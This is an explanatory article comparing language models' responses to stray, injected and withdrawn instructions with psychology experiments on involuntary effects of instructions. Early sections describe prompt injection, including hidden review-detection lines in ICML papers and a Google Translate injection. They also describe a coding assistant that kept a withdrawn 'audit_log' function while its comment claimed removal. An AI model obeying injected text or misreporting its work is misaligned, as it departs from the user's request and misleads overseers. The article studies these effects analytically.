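# How irrelevant and withdrawn instructions influence language models, compared with automatic effects of instructions in people

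## When does an instruction influence behaviour involuntarily?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, carry out requests written in ordinary language, but they sometimes also act on instructions that nobody directing them wants followed. Similarly, psychologists have found that when people hold an instruction ready for one task, it can make them perform worse on another.

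Suppose a user pastes an office memo into a chatbot and asks for a French translation. The memo contains the line "output as JSON" (a format programs use to exchange data), which a colleague typed for a different program and forgot to delete. The user expects French prose, with that line translated like the rest, but the model returns JSON.

The request for a translation is the *operative request*, what the person entitled to direct the system wants done now. The stray line is a *distractor instruction*, instruction-like text in the material the model has to process that nobody meant for the model. Su, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a test from such cases in *The Curse of Helpfulness*. Their tasks include translation, and they give "Output as JSON" as a typical leftover of a user interface. In one of their examples, the model has to extract names, places and times from an email about a server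 failure. Further down, a manager tells colleagues to put the key points of the weekly summary in a numbered list so that the slide looks neat. The model should ignore this remark because it is addressed to the colleagues.

An *injected instruction* is a command that someone other than the person the model is working for places in material the model will read, so that the model acts on it. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers of ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, put one into every paper they received. Some reviewers had agreed to work without any language model, and the organisers wanted to find those who used one anyway. For each paper, they drew two phrases at random from a dictionary of 170,000 and added a line to the PDF, invisible to a human reader, that told any model to include both phrases in the review.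 In trials shortly before the submission deadline, most models did so more than 80% of the time. The organisers caught 795 reviews this way, about 1% of the total. They were enforcing a rule, so an injected instruction need not be malicious.

A *superseded instruction* is one that used to apply, but that the user has since withdrawn or replaced, or the model has completed. In *Dead Text or Binding Clause?*, Zhu (2026) describes a user who tells a coding assistant to define an extra function, `audit_log`, in every program. The assistant complies for a few tasks and the user then withdraws the requirement, but several turns later the assistant defines `audit_log` anyway. Zhu calls this return to withdrawn behaviour *relapse*. Unlike the line in the memo and the hidden line in the PDF, the `audit_log` rule once had authority over the assistant.

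These definitions assume that someone is entitled to direct the system, and the companies that build models have published documents specifying who that is. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company's models should behave, ranks OpenAI's own rules first, then the instructions of the developer who builds a product on the model, then those of the user. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that a ranking is needed because these instructions can conflict. Quoted text and tool output have no authority unless someone higher in the ranking grants them some. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) calls those whose instructions the model Claude should give weight to "principals", and treats instructions inside a shared document as information. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should take their presence into account and act on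 the user's guidance.

It is not always clear whether an earlier instruction still applies. According to OpenAI, a later message supersedes an earlier one of the same rank if it contradicts it, overrides it or makes it irrelevant, but when it is unclear whether the user has changed the subject, the model should lean towards treating the earlier context as still relevant. So an assistant that keeps defining `audit_log` after a vague "let's keep things simple" has not clearly made a mistake.

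It can also be unclear whether the person giving an instruction is entitled to have it followed. In February 2026 people noticed that Google Translate would sometimes answer questions. The post *Prompt injection in Google Translate reveals base model behaviors behind task-specific fine-tuning* explains that a user can get an answer by entering a question in Chinese, then a line in English telling the translator to answer it in parentheses. One output was the English for "Do you think you are conscious?", followed by "(Yes)". Android Authority's *People are getting Google Translate to chat instead of translate* (2026) reported that only the newer Advanced mode did this. From the users' side nothing went wrong, because they wanted an answer. But Google offers the service for translation, and on that view the second line was just more text to translate.

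### How instructions reach a model

Software splits a text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. The model computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Each prediction depends on the whole *context*, which consists of the request, the memo with its stray line, and the reply so far. The model draws on this context through a mechanism called *attention*. For each position in the text, the model computes a weight for that position and every earlier one, then combines information from them in proportion to those weights. The weights depend on the content at each position, so a stray line can receive a large weight.

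In a chatbot, labels divide the context into messages and mark the *role*, or source, of each one: the system, the user, the assistant (the model itself), or a tool such as a web browser. OpenAI ties authority to these roles. In the usual design, however, the labels enter the model as further tokens in the same sequence. The model's predictions can depend on them, but they do not keep the text of one message from influencing how the model handles another. In the memo case, no label separates the memo from the request, because the user pasted the memo and typed the request in a single message. Su and colleagues test this arrangement alongside two others, one with the document in an earlier message than the request and one with the request in the system's message.

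After its first round of training, on very large amounts of text, a language model continues a document in some plausible way. It may follow a question with more questions. Developers therefore train it further on conversations in which requests receive fitting replies. This *instruction tuning* makes the model much more likely to follow instructions in its context. The stray line in the memo is worded like the instructions used in that training.

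### Measuring influence

A single JSON reply does not prove that the line in the memo caused it. The model might have returned JSON anyway, perhaps because the memo contained a table. The way to find out is to compare two probabilities:

influence = P(behaviour, given the context with the instruction) − P(behaviour, given the same context with neutral text of equal length in its place)

Suppose a researcher runs the translation request 100 times with the line in the memo, and the model returns JSON in 40 runs. The researcher then replaces the line with an equally long remark about the weather, and the model returns JSON in 3 runs out of 100. The influence of the line on this behaviour is 0.40 − 0.03 = 0.37, but with so few runs the true value could plausibly lie anywhere between about 0.27 and 0.47. The figure describes the runs as a group and does not show which of the 40 JSON replies would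 have been French prose without the line.

The formula follows the one Zhu uses for single requirements in a dialogue. Zhu replaces the instruction with neutral text to keep the layout fixed, so that only the instruction's content changes. Deleting the instruction would also move everything after it. In a check on ten requirements, Zhu found that deletion and replacement led to the same verdict no more often than expected by chance. Ten requirements are too few to show how large the discrepancy is in general, but the result is reason enough not to treat the two methods as interchangeable.

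A model can comply with an instruction without being influenced by it. For example, a user may ask for a program that needs no outside software when the model would have written such a program anyway. Zhu classes requirements like this as redundant. An instruction can also have a negative influence, making the behaviour it calls for less likely.

Few published figures include a comparison with what the model does without the instruction. The ICML trials come close. The chance of drawing any given pair of phrases was below one in ten billion, so a review written without the hidden line would almost never contain the right two, and the success rate of over 80% effectively measures the line's influence. Su and colleagues count an item as passed only if the model completes the task, resists all three distractors in the text and keeps the right format. A failed item may mean that the model acted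 on a distractor or only that it translated badly, and the overall score does not distinguish between them.

From here on, an influence counts as *involuntary* only if it also meets a second condition: the operative request does not call for the behaviour. The term does not assume that the system has a will. If the user had written "translate this and follow any formatting notes in it", the JSON reply would have been correct, though the line's influence might still have been 0.37. The line *should* influence the reply in one respect, because a good French translation of the memo contains the French for "output as JSON". The request calls for that but not for a reply in JSON, so the behaviour in the formula has to be specifically "replying in JSON". Zhu applies a similar condition to withdrawn requirements. A program counts as a relapse only if it does what the withdrawn rule required and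 no rule still in force requires it, so an assistant that mentions `audit_log` only to explain its removal has not relapsed.

### What "automatic" means

Psychologists would call the comparable effects in people automatic. *Automaticity* (Moors, 2016) reviews the features that researchers have associated with this term. A process may be unintended, meaning that it was not caused by a goal to engage in it. It may be hard to stop, meaning that it occurs or continues despite a goal to prevent or interrupt it. It may be efficient, needing little or no attention, or it may run outside awareness. Many authors add that it is fast.

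Moors argues that a process can have some of these features without having all of them. For example, a goal is not necessary for attention, because an object that appears suddenly draws people's attention whether or not they had a goal that would direct it there. Everyday skills can also have only some of the features. A practised typist starts on purpose and can stop at will, yet needs almost no attention to place each finger. Moors therefore advises researchers who call a process automatic to say which features they mean. The philosophical essay *On Automaticity and Control* goes further and proposes that a process is never automatic as such, only in respect of some feature of it. The reply to the memo request could be described in this way too, since its language follows from what the user asked but its format does not.

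Some of these features can be tested in a language model, and others only through a substitute.

The most direct criterion to test is whether an influence is hard to stop. A researcher adds a sentence saying that the instruction no longer applies and measures how far the influence falls. Zhu did this with one sentence recording that the instruction had been withdrawn, and used an irrelevant sentence of nearly the same length as a control to check whether any added sentence would have the same effect.

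Intention is harder to judge, since it is unclear whether a model has goals of the relevant kind. The second condition above stands in for it. That condition depends on what the user called for, which an observer can check without settling what the model was aiming at, if anything.

To test whether an effect is efficient, psychologists occupy people's attention with a second task and see whether the effect survives. This test has no obvious equivalent for language models, because attention in a model is a calculation that has little in common with the limited capacity psychologists study. Zhu varied the number of requirements in a dialogue between two and eight, which looks like a similar kind of load, but more requirements also give the model more chances to confuse the one the user withdrew with those still in force. That confusion could itself cause a rise in relapse. Speed is also hard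 to test, because a model of the usual kind does roughly the same amount of computation for each token. The nearest test is to compare replies a model gives at once with replies it gives after writing out its reasoning, as Su and colleagues do.

Nobody has a test for awareness in a model, but researchers can check whether its statements about an instruction match its behaviour. In some of Zhu's dialogues, the model defined `audit_log` right beside its own comment that it had removed the function as the user requested. In a person, such a mismatch would be some evidence that the behaviour happened outside awareness, but in a model it shows only that the comment is not a reliable guide to the code.

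The discussion so far concerns how to detect an involuntary influence, not what an instruction does to the system that receives it. Philosophical work on dispositions and on endorsement suggests two descriptions of that effect. An instruction might install a *disposition*, a tendency to respond in a certain way under a certain condition, as a glass tends to break when dropped. Or the system might adopt the instruction as an *endorsed goal*, which it accepts as its own, weighs against reasons and can give up. If the `audit_log` rule was a goal that the assistant gave up when the user withdrew the rule, the function should disappear from the next program. If the rule was a disposition, it might persist after the withdrawal.

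## How do instructions affect people who are busy with another task?

People who have read an instruction for a later task respond more slowly and make more mistakes when their current task requires a different response to the same stimulus. Psychologists call this the *instruction-based congruency effect*. The delay is usually less than a tenth of a second, but it occurs even when people have never carried out the instruction.

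The usual explanation goes back to the nineteenth century. Sigmund Exner (1879), a physiologist who measured how fast people react to signals, observed that the effort of will in such an experiment comes before the signal. The person gets ready, and when the signal arrives the hand moves without a further decision. Robert Woodworth's textbook *Experimental Psychology* (1938) describes such a reaction as a *prepared reflex*. The stimulus sets off the response, as in a knee jerk, but only because the person has prepared for it. Nachshon Meiran and colleagues (2012) called the phenomenon "intention-based reflexivity", as Longman, Liefooghe and Verbruggen (2019) recount in *How Does the (Re)Presentation of Instructions Influence Their Implementation?*

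In Exner's experiments, the prepared response was also the one the person wanted to make. Later researchers separated the two by presenting the stimulus when people were supposed to do something else with it.

### The inducer-diagnostic procedure

*Instruction-based task-rule congruency effects* (Liefooghe, Wenke and De Houwer, 2012) introduced a procedure with two tasks. People receive an instruction for the *inducer task*, which they will do later. They first do the *diagnostic task*, in which the researchers look for an effect of that instruction.

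Each run begins with two stimulus-response mappings on a screen, for example "if N, press left; if P, press right". The participant studies them for up to 20 seconds and presses the space bar. Three quarters of a second later, a black N or P appears. When the letter is black, the participant ignores which letter it is and presses a key to report whether it is upright or italic, for example left for upright and right for italic. After 4, 8 or 16 of these judgements, a green letter appears, and the participant must apply the mappings from the start of the run. Participants cannot predict when the green letter will come, so they have a reason to keep the mappings ready. The next run uses two new symbols.

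With these rules, four kinds of black letter can appear:

| Black letter | Correct key now | Key assigned to the letter for later | Trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| N, upright | left | left | congruent |
| N, italic | right | left | incongruent |
| P, italic | right | right | congruent |
| P, upright | left | right | incongruent |

If people could set the mappings aside until the green letter came, they would be equally fast on all four. The effect is the difference between two averages:

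effect = mean reaction time on incongruent trials − mean reaction time on congruent trials

Liefooghe and colleagues timed only correct responses, and used only runs in which the participant also responded correctly to the green letter, since a mistake there might mean that the participant had forgotten the mappings. In their first experiment, 17 students at Ghent University used the same two keys for both tasks. They averaged 715 ms on incongruent trials and 697 ms on congruent ones, a difference of 18 ms. They pressed the wrong key on 7% of incongruent trials and 3% of congruent ones. The instruction for later therefore seldom made people press the wrong key, but it slightly slowed their correct responses on average.

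Each pair of symbols appeared in only one run, so nobody had practised the mappings. In the better-known Stroop effect, by contrast, people are slow to name the green ink of the word "red" because they have been reading words for years.

### Effects on the first trial

Meiran and colleagues (2015) questioned whether participants in this procedure really have no practice. Someone who sees an italic N and presses left by mistake has in effect practiced the mapping for the later task. That slip might leave a memory linking N with the left key, which might slow responses to N for the rest of the run. Researchers can rule this out by looking at the first trial after the instruction, before any slip could occur.

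Oshrit Cohen-Kdoshay and Meiran had already studied the effects of new instructions in 2007 and 2009 with a version of the *flanker task*, in which people respond to a symbol in the middle of a row and ignore the symbols on either side. At the start of each block, the researchers gave people new symbols and a new rule, such as "if the number is even, press left; if it is odd, press right". People were slower when the outer symbols called for the other key, as when a 4 stood between 7s. This happened early in the block in the 2007 experiments, and on the first trial in 2009. These results show that an instruction can take effect immediately, but the rule that caused the interference was also the rule for the task people were doing. As Liefooghe and colleagues point out, the experiments therefore don't show whether an instruction for one task can interfere with another.

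The NEXT procedure, which Meiran and colleagues published in 2015, tests whether instructions for one task affect people while they do another. The participant sees, for example, an X on the left of the screen and a Y on the right, which means "X, press left; Y, press right". These mappings apply only when a symbol appears in green. Before that, the participant sees X or Y in red up to five times and has to press the same key each time, say the right one, to move on to the next screen. These key presses require no decision, yet people press the right key more slowly for a red X than for a red Y. Meiran and colleagues found the effect on the first red symbol, so accidental practice cannot be its only cause.

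Practice still affects how strong these effects are. *Learning through instructions vs. learning through practice* (Wenke, De Houwer and colleagues, 2014) compared outer symbols that people had already responded to with ones they knew only from the instructions. Both interfered, but the merely instructed symbols interfered less, and their effect shrank as people practised the task.

### Why the two main procedures give different sizes

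The inducer-diagnostic procedure usually yields an effect of about 20 ms, compared with 40 to 100 ms for NEXT. To find out why, Amir, Peleg and Meiran (2021), in *Automatic effects of instructions*, applied the same analysis to existing data from both procedures. The data came from 182 students at Ghent who had done the inducer-diagnostic procedure and 175 students at Ben-Gurion University in Israel who had done NEXT.

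Part of the difference came from how researchers treat the first trial after the instruction, where the effect is largest. Those who use NEXT include it because they regard it as the purest measure of the instruction's effect. The Ghent researchers often leave it out because people are also switching from reading to responding on that trial. With the first trial left out and the same number of later trials counted, the effects were 14 ms in the inducer-diagnostic data and 32 ms in the NEXT data. When Amir and colleagues included the first trial, the effects rose to 18 and 50 ms. On the first trial alone, they were 37 and 72 ms. How researchers treat the first trial therefore accounts for somewhat less than half of the difference.

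People also respond at different speeds in the two procedures, because pressing a fixed key takes less time than judging whether a letter is italic. But when Amir and colleagues compared responses of similar speed, the effects still differed, at 22 and 63 ms. In a new experiment with 99 students, they changed two features of NEXT to resemble the other procedure. Some participants read the mappings as sentences ("If X press left") instead of seeing the symbols on the left and right, and some had to choose between two keys in the present task. Neither change made the effect smaller. Much of the difference therefore remains unexplained, and effect sizes in milliseconds cannot be compared directly between the two procedures.

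The 2012 experiments had fewer than 20 people in each group, but the Ghent data showed an effect of about the same size with ten times as many people.

### Do instructions activate the response?

A participant might respond slowly to an italic N because the left hand had begun to move, or because it takes time to resolve the mismatch between remembering that N goes with left and having to press right. We cannot tell from reaction times alone which explanation is right, but recordings of brain activity can help.

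In *Automatic Motor Activation by Mere Instruction* (2014), Everaert, Theeuwes and colleagues used scalp electrodes to record the brain activity of 20 students doing the inducer-diagnostic procedure, with three-letter nonsense words such as "ady" in place of single symbols. Each side of the brain controls the hand on the opposite side. Shortly before a person presses a key, the voltage over the side that controls the responding hand becomes more negative than over the other side. Researchers call this difference the *lateralized readiness potential*. They subtract the voltage on the same side as the correct hand from the voltage on the opposite side, so the value is negative when the correct hand is more active and positive when the wrong hand is. If the instruction activates a response, the value on incongruent trials should briefly turn positive before it turns negative.

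The students showed a reaction-time effect of 17 ms (663 against 646), and the recordings contained the predicted positive bump on incongruent trials. Everaert and colleagues found the bump most clearly on slow trials, between 200 and 250 ms after the nonsense word appeared. The bump was not statistically reliable when they averaged all trials and aligned the recordings with the word's appearance. It was reliable about 400 ms before the key press when they aligned the recordings with the press.

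This is moderate evidence that the wrong hand became active. The researchers tested six short time windows around each bump, and the significant results had p-values between 0.02 and 0.05, which could easily arise by chance in one of several tests. But the bump appeared where earlier studies of interference had found one, and the correct hand was on average less active on incongruent trials than on congruent ones, as the explanation predicts. However, a wave over the front of the head about 300 ms after the stimulus usually grows larger when two responses conflict, and here it did not. Everaert and colleagues suggest that instructions may activate responses by a different route than practice does.

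### How closely must the situation match the instruction?

An instruction can affect responses to things it does not explicitly mention. Jan De Houwer and colleagues (2005) told people to say "bee" or "boo" in response to the words "left" and "right" and to arrows pointing left and right. Before that task, people had to say the same syllables in response to the colour of a dot. The words and arrows never appeared, but if "bee" was the answer for "left", people still said it slightly faster when the dot was on the left. The experiment partly relied on people's existing tendency to respond towards the side where something appears.

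Longman and colleagues varied the wording of the instruction in NEXT and counted only the first trial. In one experiment, 40 students either saw the drawings they would have to respond to or read only a name, such as "guitars". The effect was 141 ms after the drawings and 90 ms after the names, but this difference is too uncertain to count as established. Another experiment, also with 40 students, used broader categories such as "fruit". The effect was 66 ms and was no smaller for the more abstract categories. An instruction about fruit can therefore affect people who see a picture of a red apple, even if the instruction didn't mention that picture, although they must first recognise the apple as a fruit.

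The evidence about responses is less consistent. In the first experiment of Liefooghe and colleagues, a second group used different fingers for the two tasks, and a third group said "left" or "right" aloud in the current task while preparing to press keys in the later one. The effect was 32 ms in the second group and 20 ms in the third, no smaller than the 18 ms in the group that used the same keys for both tasks, although the third group showed no effect in errors. The researchers concluded that people prepare something as abstract as "N: left" rather than the movement of a particular finger.

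Longman and colleagues found the opposite in NEXT. Their 48 students pressed a key with a finger in the present task and prepared to respond with the same fingers, other fingers, or their feet on pedals. The effect was 79 ms for the same fingers, about 17 ms for other fingers, and 16 ms for the feet, and neither of the two smaller effects differed reliably from zero. The researchers offer three explanations. Their participants switched often between fingers and feet, and may have learned to keep the responses separate. A task with a choice between two keys, like judging whether letters are upright or italic, may be more open to interference than a task with one fixed key. Finally, practice may have contributed to the 2012 results, which included trials after the first.

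The two sets of results may be more similar than they look. The remaining 16 or 17 ms in NEXT is close to the 18 to 32 ms in the 2012 experiment. Preparing "left" in general might add about 20 ms in both procedures, while preparing a particular finger might add more only in NEXT. Testing this would require enough participants to distinguish a 17 ms effect from no effect.

*Action-effect instructions* tell people what an action will produce, rather than what to do when something appears. Theeuwes and colleagues (2015) gave people such instructions in three experiments. The later study *Unintentional response priming from verbal action–effect instructions* gives the example "If you press left, 'P' appears". Before using this information, people judged whether letters, including P, were upright or italic. They responded to P faster when the correct key was the left one than when it was the right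 one.

Participants were instructed to produce a P by pressing left in a later task. Nobody had told them to press left on seeing a P, yet seeing the letter influenced their key presses. A prepared reflex therefore need not copy a rule in the instruction. But participants still had a reason to prepare the action, because they would need it in the later task. The result shows that more kinds of instruction can interfere with another task, but it doesn't show that they can do so without preparation.

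### Memory and preparation

Interference from instructions seems more fragile than interference from long practice, which survives when people have to keep other things in mind. Cohen-Kdoshay and Meiran found in 2007 that their flanker effect disappeared under an additional memory load. Liefooghe and colleagues mention an unpublished experiment in which they found no effect when they gave people four mappings instead of two. They suggest that the same limit could explain why Florian Waszak and colleagues (2008), who gave people eight mappings, saw interference only from those that people had already carried out. Eder and Dignath (2017), in *Influence of Verbal Instructions on Effect-Based Action Control*, take the loss of the effect under load as a sign that people must hold the instruction actively in working memory, the small store for what they are currently using.

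Pereg and Meiran (2019) found a different pattern in *Rapid instructed task learning (but not automatic effects of instructions) is influenced …*. When people had more new rules to hold in NEXT, they later carried out the rules less well, but the interference beforehand was no smaller. The experiment by Amir and colleagues gives little support to the idea that a task with a single fixed key leaves enough memory free for the extra rules, since a choice between two keys did not reduce the effect either. Whether the effect is efficient, one of the features psychologists associate with automatic processes, may therefore depend on the kind of load.

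Preparation matters as well as memory. Liefooghe, De Houwer and Wenke, in *Instruction-based response activation depends on task preparation* (2013), found that the effect disappeared when people often learned during a run that the inducer task would not go ahead. These people had less reason to get ready. They also had less reason to remember the mappings, so the result does not by itself separate the two. (Experiments on intentions that people have already completed or cancelled use other procedures.)

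Meiran and colleagues (2015) varied the value of preparation in another way, by having some participants apply the new rules only twice in each round and others ten times. The interference faded over successive red symbols only in the group that applied the rules ten times. The researchers reasoned that people who will use a rule ten times can learn it as they go, while those who will use it twice have to be ready from the start.

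If the effect is a by-product of good preparation, people who show more of it should also do better on the later task. Senne Braem and colleagues (2019) found this with the inducer-diagnostic procedure. In NEXT, however, Meiran and colleagues (2016) found that people with a larger effect were slower to carry out the new rules. Amir and colleagues reanalysed the NEXT data with the methods used for the inducer-diagnostic data and still found a strong correlation between larger effects and slower responses (0.61 among 166 people). The two groups of participants came from different universities, so differences between the people, as well as the procedures, might explain the contrast. Either way, a large effect is not a reliable sign of good preparation.

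### Is the intention to act necessary?

The prepared-reflex account holds that an instruction interferes with another task because people prepare to carry it out. Someone who only has to remember "if N, press left" should therefore show no interference. Liefooghe and colleagues tested this in the second experiment of their 2012 paper, with four groups of 18 students. All groups read two mappings, judged whether letters were upright or italic, and then took a test on the mappings.

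The first group had to apply the mappings to a green letter, as before. The second saw a pair of mappings on the screen, either the original pair or the same letters with the keys swapped, and indicated whether it matched. The third heard the experimenter read the pair aloud instead. The fourth had to recite the mappings from memory. So only the first group expected to press a key in response to the letter.

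| What people had to do with the mappings | Incongruent | Congruent | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply them | 760 ms | 737 ms | 23 ms |
| Recognise them on screen | 670 ms | 681 ms | −11 ms |
| Recognise them when read aloud | 640 ms | 654 ms | −14 ms |
| Recite them | 691 ms | 692 ms | −1 ms |

Errors followed the same pattern. The group that had to apply the mappings made mistakes on 5% of incongruent and 2% of congruent trials, while the other groups had equal error rates on both. The people who had to recite the mappings studied them for eight seconds on average, twice as long as the group that had to apply them, so they had not neglected them.

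Liefooghe and colleagues explained the result by distinguishing two kinds of working memory. *Declarative* working memory holds information that a person can report, and *procedural* working memory holds rules in a form that can guide action. On their account, someone who reads "if N, press left" first holds the rule in declarative form. Preparing to act on the rule converts it to procedural form, and seeing an N can activate a response only after that conversion.

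The 23 ms effect comes from only 18 people and has a margin of error of nearly 20 ms. The test for a difference among the four groups also only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance. But small numbers alone do not explain why the people who only memorised the mappings showed no such effect. Those 54 people were about 9 ms faster on incongruent trials, with a margin of error of about 12 ms, so an undetected slowdown of 20 ms is unlikely under the conditions of this experiment.

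Two of the same researchers, Liefooghe and De Houwer (2018), later reached a different conclusion in *Automatic effects of instructions do not require the intention to execute these instructions*. In four experiments, people kept mappings in mind so that they could recognise them later. The researchers concluded that this can be enough to produce the effect.

The two papers can both be right, since the first shows that memorising an instruction does not always produce interference and the second shows that it sometimes does. Together they count against the claim that people must intend to carry out an instruction for it to interfere, but not against the claim that intending to do so makes interference more likely.

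They also leave open how people memorise instructions. A participant who wants to remember "if N, press left" may imagine pressing the left key because that makes the pairing easier to remember. The participant would then have prepared the response without intending to make it, so the prepared reflex would require preparation but not intention. Alternatively, people may only know that N goes with left, and the interference may come from a mismatch between that knowledge and the key they have to press.

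The 2024 study *Instructing somebody else to act* used another way to separate instructions from a person's own plans. One participant, the instructor, judged the letters, while a partner was to do the later task that used the mappings. In the second experiment, there was weak evidence that instructors made fewer errors on congruent trials, and their reaction times did not differ reliably. The clearest difference was in a score that divides reaction time by the proportion of correct answers, so slower responses and more errors both raise it. Instructors scored 641 on congruent trials and 654 on incongruent trials. This was not the planned main analysis, so the result needs to be replicated. If it holds up, an instruction can interfere with people even when they expect someone else to carry it out. The researchers suggest that instructors represent their partner's movements as if they were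 their own, which would also be a form of preparation.

Recordings of the motor potential could help decide between these explanations. Everaert and colleagues recorded it in people who expected to act on the mappings. If the wrong hand also became active in people who only had to recognise the mappings, memorising them would be enough to prepare a response. If it did not, and these people still did worse on incongruent trials, a mismatch in what they knew would be the more likely cause.

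## What happens in people after an instruction is cancelled?

People sometimes keep carrying out an instruction after an experimenter tells them to stop. In the experiments on the instruction-based congruency effect, participants still had to use the instruction later, so they had a reason to keep it ready. Other researchers remove that reason by cancelling the instruction, then test whether the stimulus still triggers the response.

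This research belongs to the study of *prospective memory*, the ability to remember to do something later, such as taking a pill after dinner. The familiar failure is forgetting the pill, but people can also make a *commission error*, which means carrying out an intention after they have completed it or someone has cancelled it, such as taking the pill twice.

Bugg and Scullin (2013), in *Controlling Intentions*, gave students an *ongoing task* of pressing one key when a string of letters on a screen was a word and another when it was not. The students were also told to press Q whenever they saw either of two *cues*, "corn" or "dancer", which would appear on a red background. They wrote this instruction down and did a vocabulary test. In a first block of 80 strings, the cues appeared four times and the students nearly always pressed Q. A message in capital letters then told them that the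 Q task was finished and that they should not perform it again. After a break, they did a second block of 260 strings, in which the cues appeared ten times on the same red background. The correct response to a cue was now the key for "word", and pressing Q was a *commission error*.

Scullin and Bugg (2013) used a similar procedure in *Failing to Forget* and found commission errors in about a quarter of 70 students, although the second block contained only one old cue. The students had to type with one hand and keep the other in their lap, so a resting finger could not press Q by accident. About 94% said they had believed that the task was over, and the results were the same without those who expressed any doubt.

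One student wrote, "I felt like I automatically hit the Q". Another explained pressing it as "better safe than sorry", which sounds more like a choice. Both presses are involuntary influences as defined earlier, because the instruction to press Q had been cancelled, but only the first looks automatic in the sense of unintended.

### Errors and slowing

A person who correctly presses the key for "word" may still do so slowly because the old cue has brought Q to mind. To measure this, researchers need *control cues*. A word on a red background stands out, and people tend to pause at anything unusual, whether or not they ever had an instruction about it. The comparison is therefore with a word that is just as rare and conspicuous but was never a cue, such as "fish" on a blue background:

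aftereffect = mean reaction time to old cues − mean reaction time to control cues

Suppose people take 700 ms for ordinary words, 760 ms for "fish" on blue and 800 ms for "corn" on red. "Corn" on red would then take 100 ms longer than ordinary words, but only 40 ms of that would come from the old instruction.

*Aftereffects and Deactivation of Completed Prospective Memory Intentions* (Möschl, Fischer and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 36 studies. In most of the studies that showed people their old cues again, people responded more slowly to them than to control cues, made commission errors, or both. The slowing was generally medium to large, but some studies found no commission errors. Most studies had only 9 to 40 people per group, so they give very imprecise estimates of how much a given condition raises the risk of an error.

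Slow responses can be hard to interpret. In some older studies, people memorised two lists of actions, such as setting a table and clearing a desk, and carried out one of them. Afterwards they were often slower to recognise words from the list they had carried out. The researchers took this to mean that the mind suppresses a completed intention. But Möschl and colleagues point out that the words might instead have brought the intention back to mind, where it interfered with people's responses.

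Kurtz, Scherbaum and colleagues (2022), in *Dissociating sub-processes of aftereffects of completed intentions*, tested whether an old cue triggers the old response directly or merely strikes people as odd, so that they search their memory for the reason. People responded with a computer mouse, which let the researchers follow each response as it developed. The movements fitted direct triggering better, because people started on the old response and then corrected their movement. This suggests that slowing and commission errors can come from the same process, with an error occurring when the correction fails.

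### Instructions people never carried out

Bugg and Scullin found that an instruction was harder to drop when people had not practised it. Some of their students never saw a cue in the first block, so they held the instruction throughout but never pressed Q. In a second experiment, another group wrote the instruction down three times and then learned, just before the first block, that the experimenters had cancelled it. Streeper and Bugg (2020), in *Deactivation of prospective memory intentions*, later varied how often people carried out the instruction, using only one of the two cue words in the first block. Each group in the table had between 20 and 27 members.

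| Experiment | What people had done before the second block | Made a commission error |
|---|---|---|
| Bugg and Scullin, first | Pressed Q for both words | 0% |
| | Never pressed Q | 56% |
| Bugg and Scullin, second | Pressed Q for both words | 0% |
| | Never pressed Q | 46% |
| | Never pressed Q, instruction cancelled at once | 40% |
| Streeper and Bugg, first | Pressed Q four times for one word | 21% |
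| | Pressed Q once | 50% |
| | Never pressed Q | 75% |
| Streeper and Bugg, last | Pressed Q four times for one word | 42% |
| | Pressed Q once | 52% |
| | Never pressed Q | 54% |

The people whose instruction the experimenters cancelled immediately are the closest match to a reader who has only read an instruction. They had no habit or memory of pressing Q, so their errors must come from the instruction itself. The match is imperfect because these students had accepted the instruction as one they would soon carry out, unlike someone who reads an instruction meant for a colleague. The coding assistant that defined `audit_log` for several tasks before the user withdrew the rule is more like the people who had pressed Q.

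It is uncertain how much performing an instruction before it is cancelled affects later errors. None of the 50 people who had pressed Q for both words in Bugg and Scullin's experiments made an error, but about a quarter did in Scullin and Bugg's. This may be because Scullin and Bugg told people only that the task was finished, not that they should not perform it again. In Streeper and Bugg's last experiment, the three groups did not differ reliably. When Streeper and Bugg combined their experiments, 31% of those who had pressed Q four times made an error, against 51% of those who had pressed it once, a barely statistically significant difference. Bugg and Scullin also mention an experiment by another team in which practice raised the number of errors, but only when people were distracted.

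The word "again" in the cancellation message may have inflated some of the error rates. People who had never pressed Q might have thought that a message telling them not to press it again was a mistake. When Streeper and Bugg left the word out for this group in their last experiment, 54% made errors instead of 75%, though this drop could be due to chance. The word cannot explain the whole effect, because 40% of people still made an error when Bugg and Scullin cancelled the instruction immediately with a message that did not contain it.

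Carrying out an instruction may make it easier to drop because, according to an old idea named after the psychologist Bluma Zeigarnik, unfinished tasks create a tension that keeps them in mind. Bugg and Scullin tested this with 40 students who saw only one of their two cue words in the first block, four times, so all of them had a chance to carry out the instruction. In the second block, 10% pressed Q when the first old cue was the word they had already responded to, compared with 35% when it was the other word. This difference just missed statistical significance, but it suggests that people drop an instruction cue by cue, which a general feeling of having finished would not explain. Bugg and Scullin propose that each press of Q leaves a memory of that word together with that response, and that people can attach a "stop" to this memory when they hear that the task is over, whereas people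 who have never pressed Q have no such memory to attach it to.

Practice also changed what triggered the response. For some participants, Streeper and Bugg made the first conspicuous item in the second block a new word on the old background colour. Of the 48 people in these groups who had never pressed Q, only one pressed it for the new word. Those who had pressed it four times pressed it about as often for the new word as for an old cue (22% and 29%). Practice seems to have linked the response to the colour, whereas people who had only read the instruction still responded to the words it named.

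### Why the old response returns

Researchers have proposed three main explanations for commission errors. One is *spontaneous retrieval*: the cue brings the response back to mind even though the person is no longer looking out for it. Another is *continued monitoring*, which means that people go on searching for the cue after they should have stopped. The third is *failed inhibition*, in which people remember the old response and do not manage to hold it back. In their simplest forms, these explanations predict different things:

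| Explanation | If the cue is conspicuous | If the ongoing task is demanding | In older people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous retrieval | More errors | No change | No change |
| Continued monitoring | Little change, since people are searching anyway | Fewer errors, since less attention is left for searching | Fewer errors, if they have less attention to spare |
| Failed inhibition | No change | More errors | More errors, if their control is weaker |

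Mello, Matos and Albuquerque (2024), in *The role of cue salience in prospective memory commission errors*, tested the prediction about conspicuous cues with students in Portugal, who were told to press Q if a word contained a certain syllable. No such word appeared in the first block, so nobody had carried out the instruction when the researchers cancelled it. In the second block, 13 of 24 people made a commission error when the cues had a coloured background, compared with 6 of 26 when the cues looked like the other words. The difference is 31 percentage points, though with groups this small it could plausibly be from about 5 to 57. The researchers had excluded anyone who could not recall the task or its cancellation at the end, so forgetting the cancellation is an unlikely cause.

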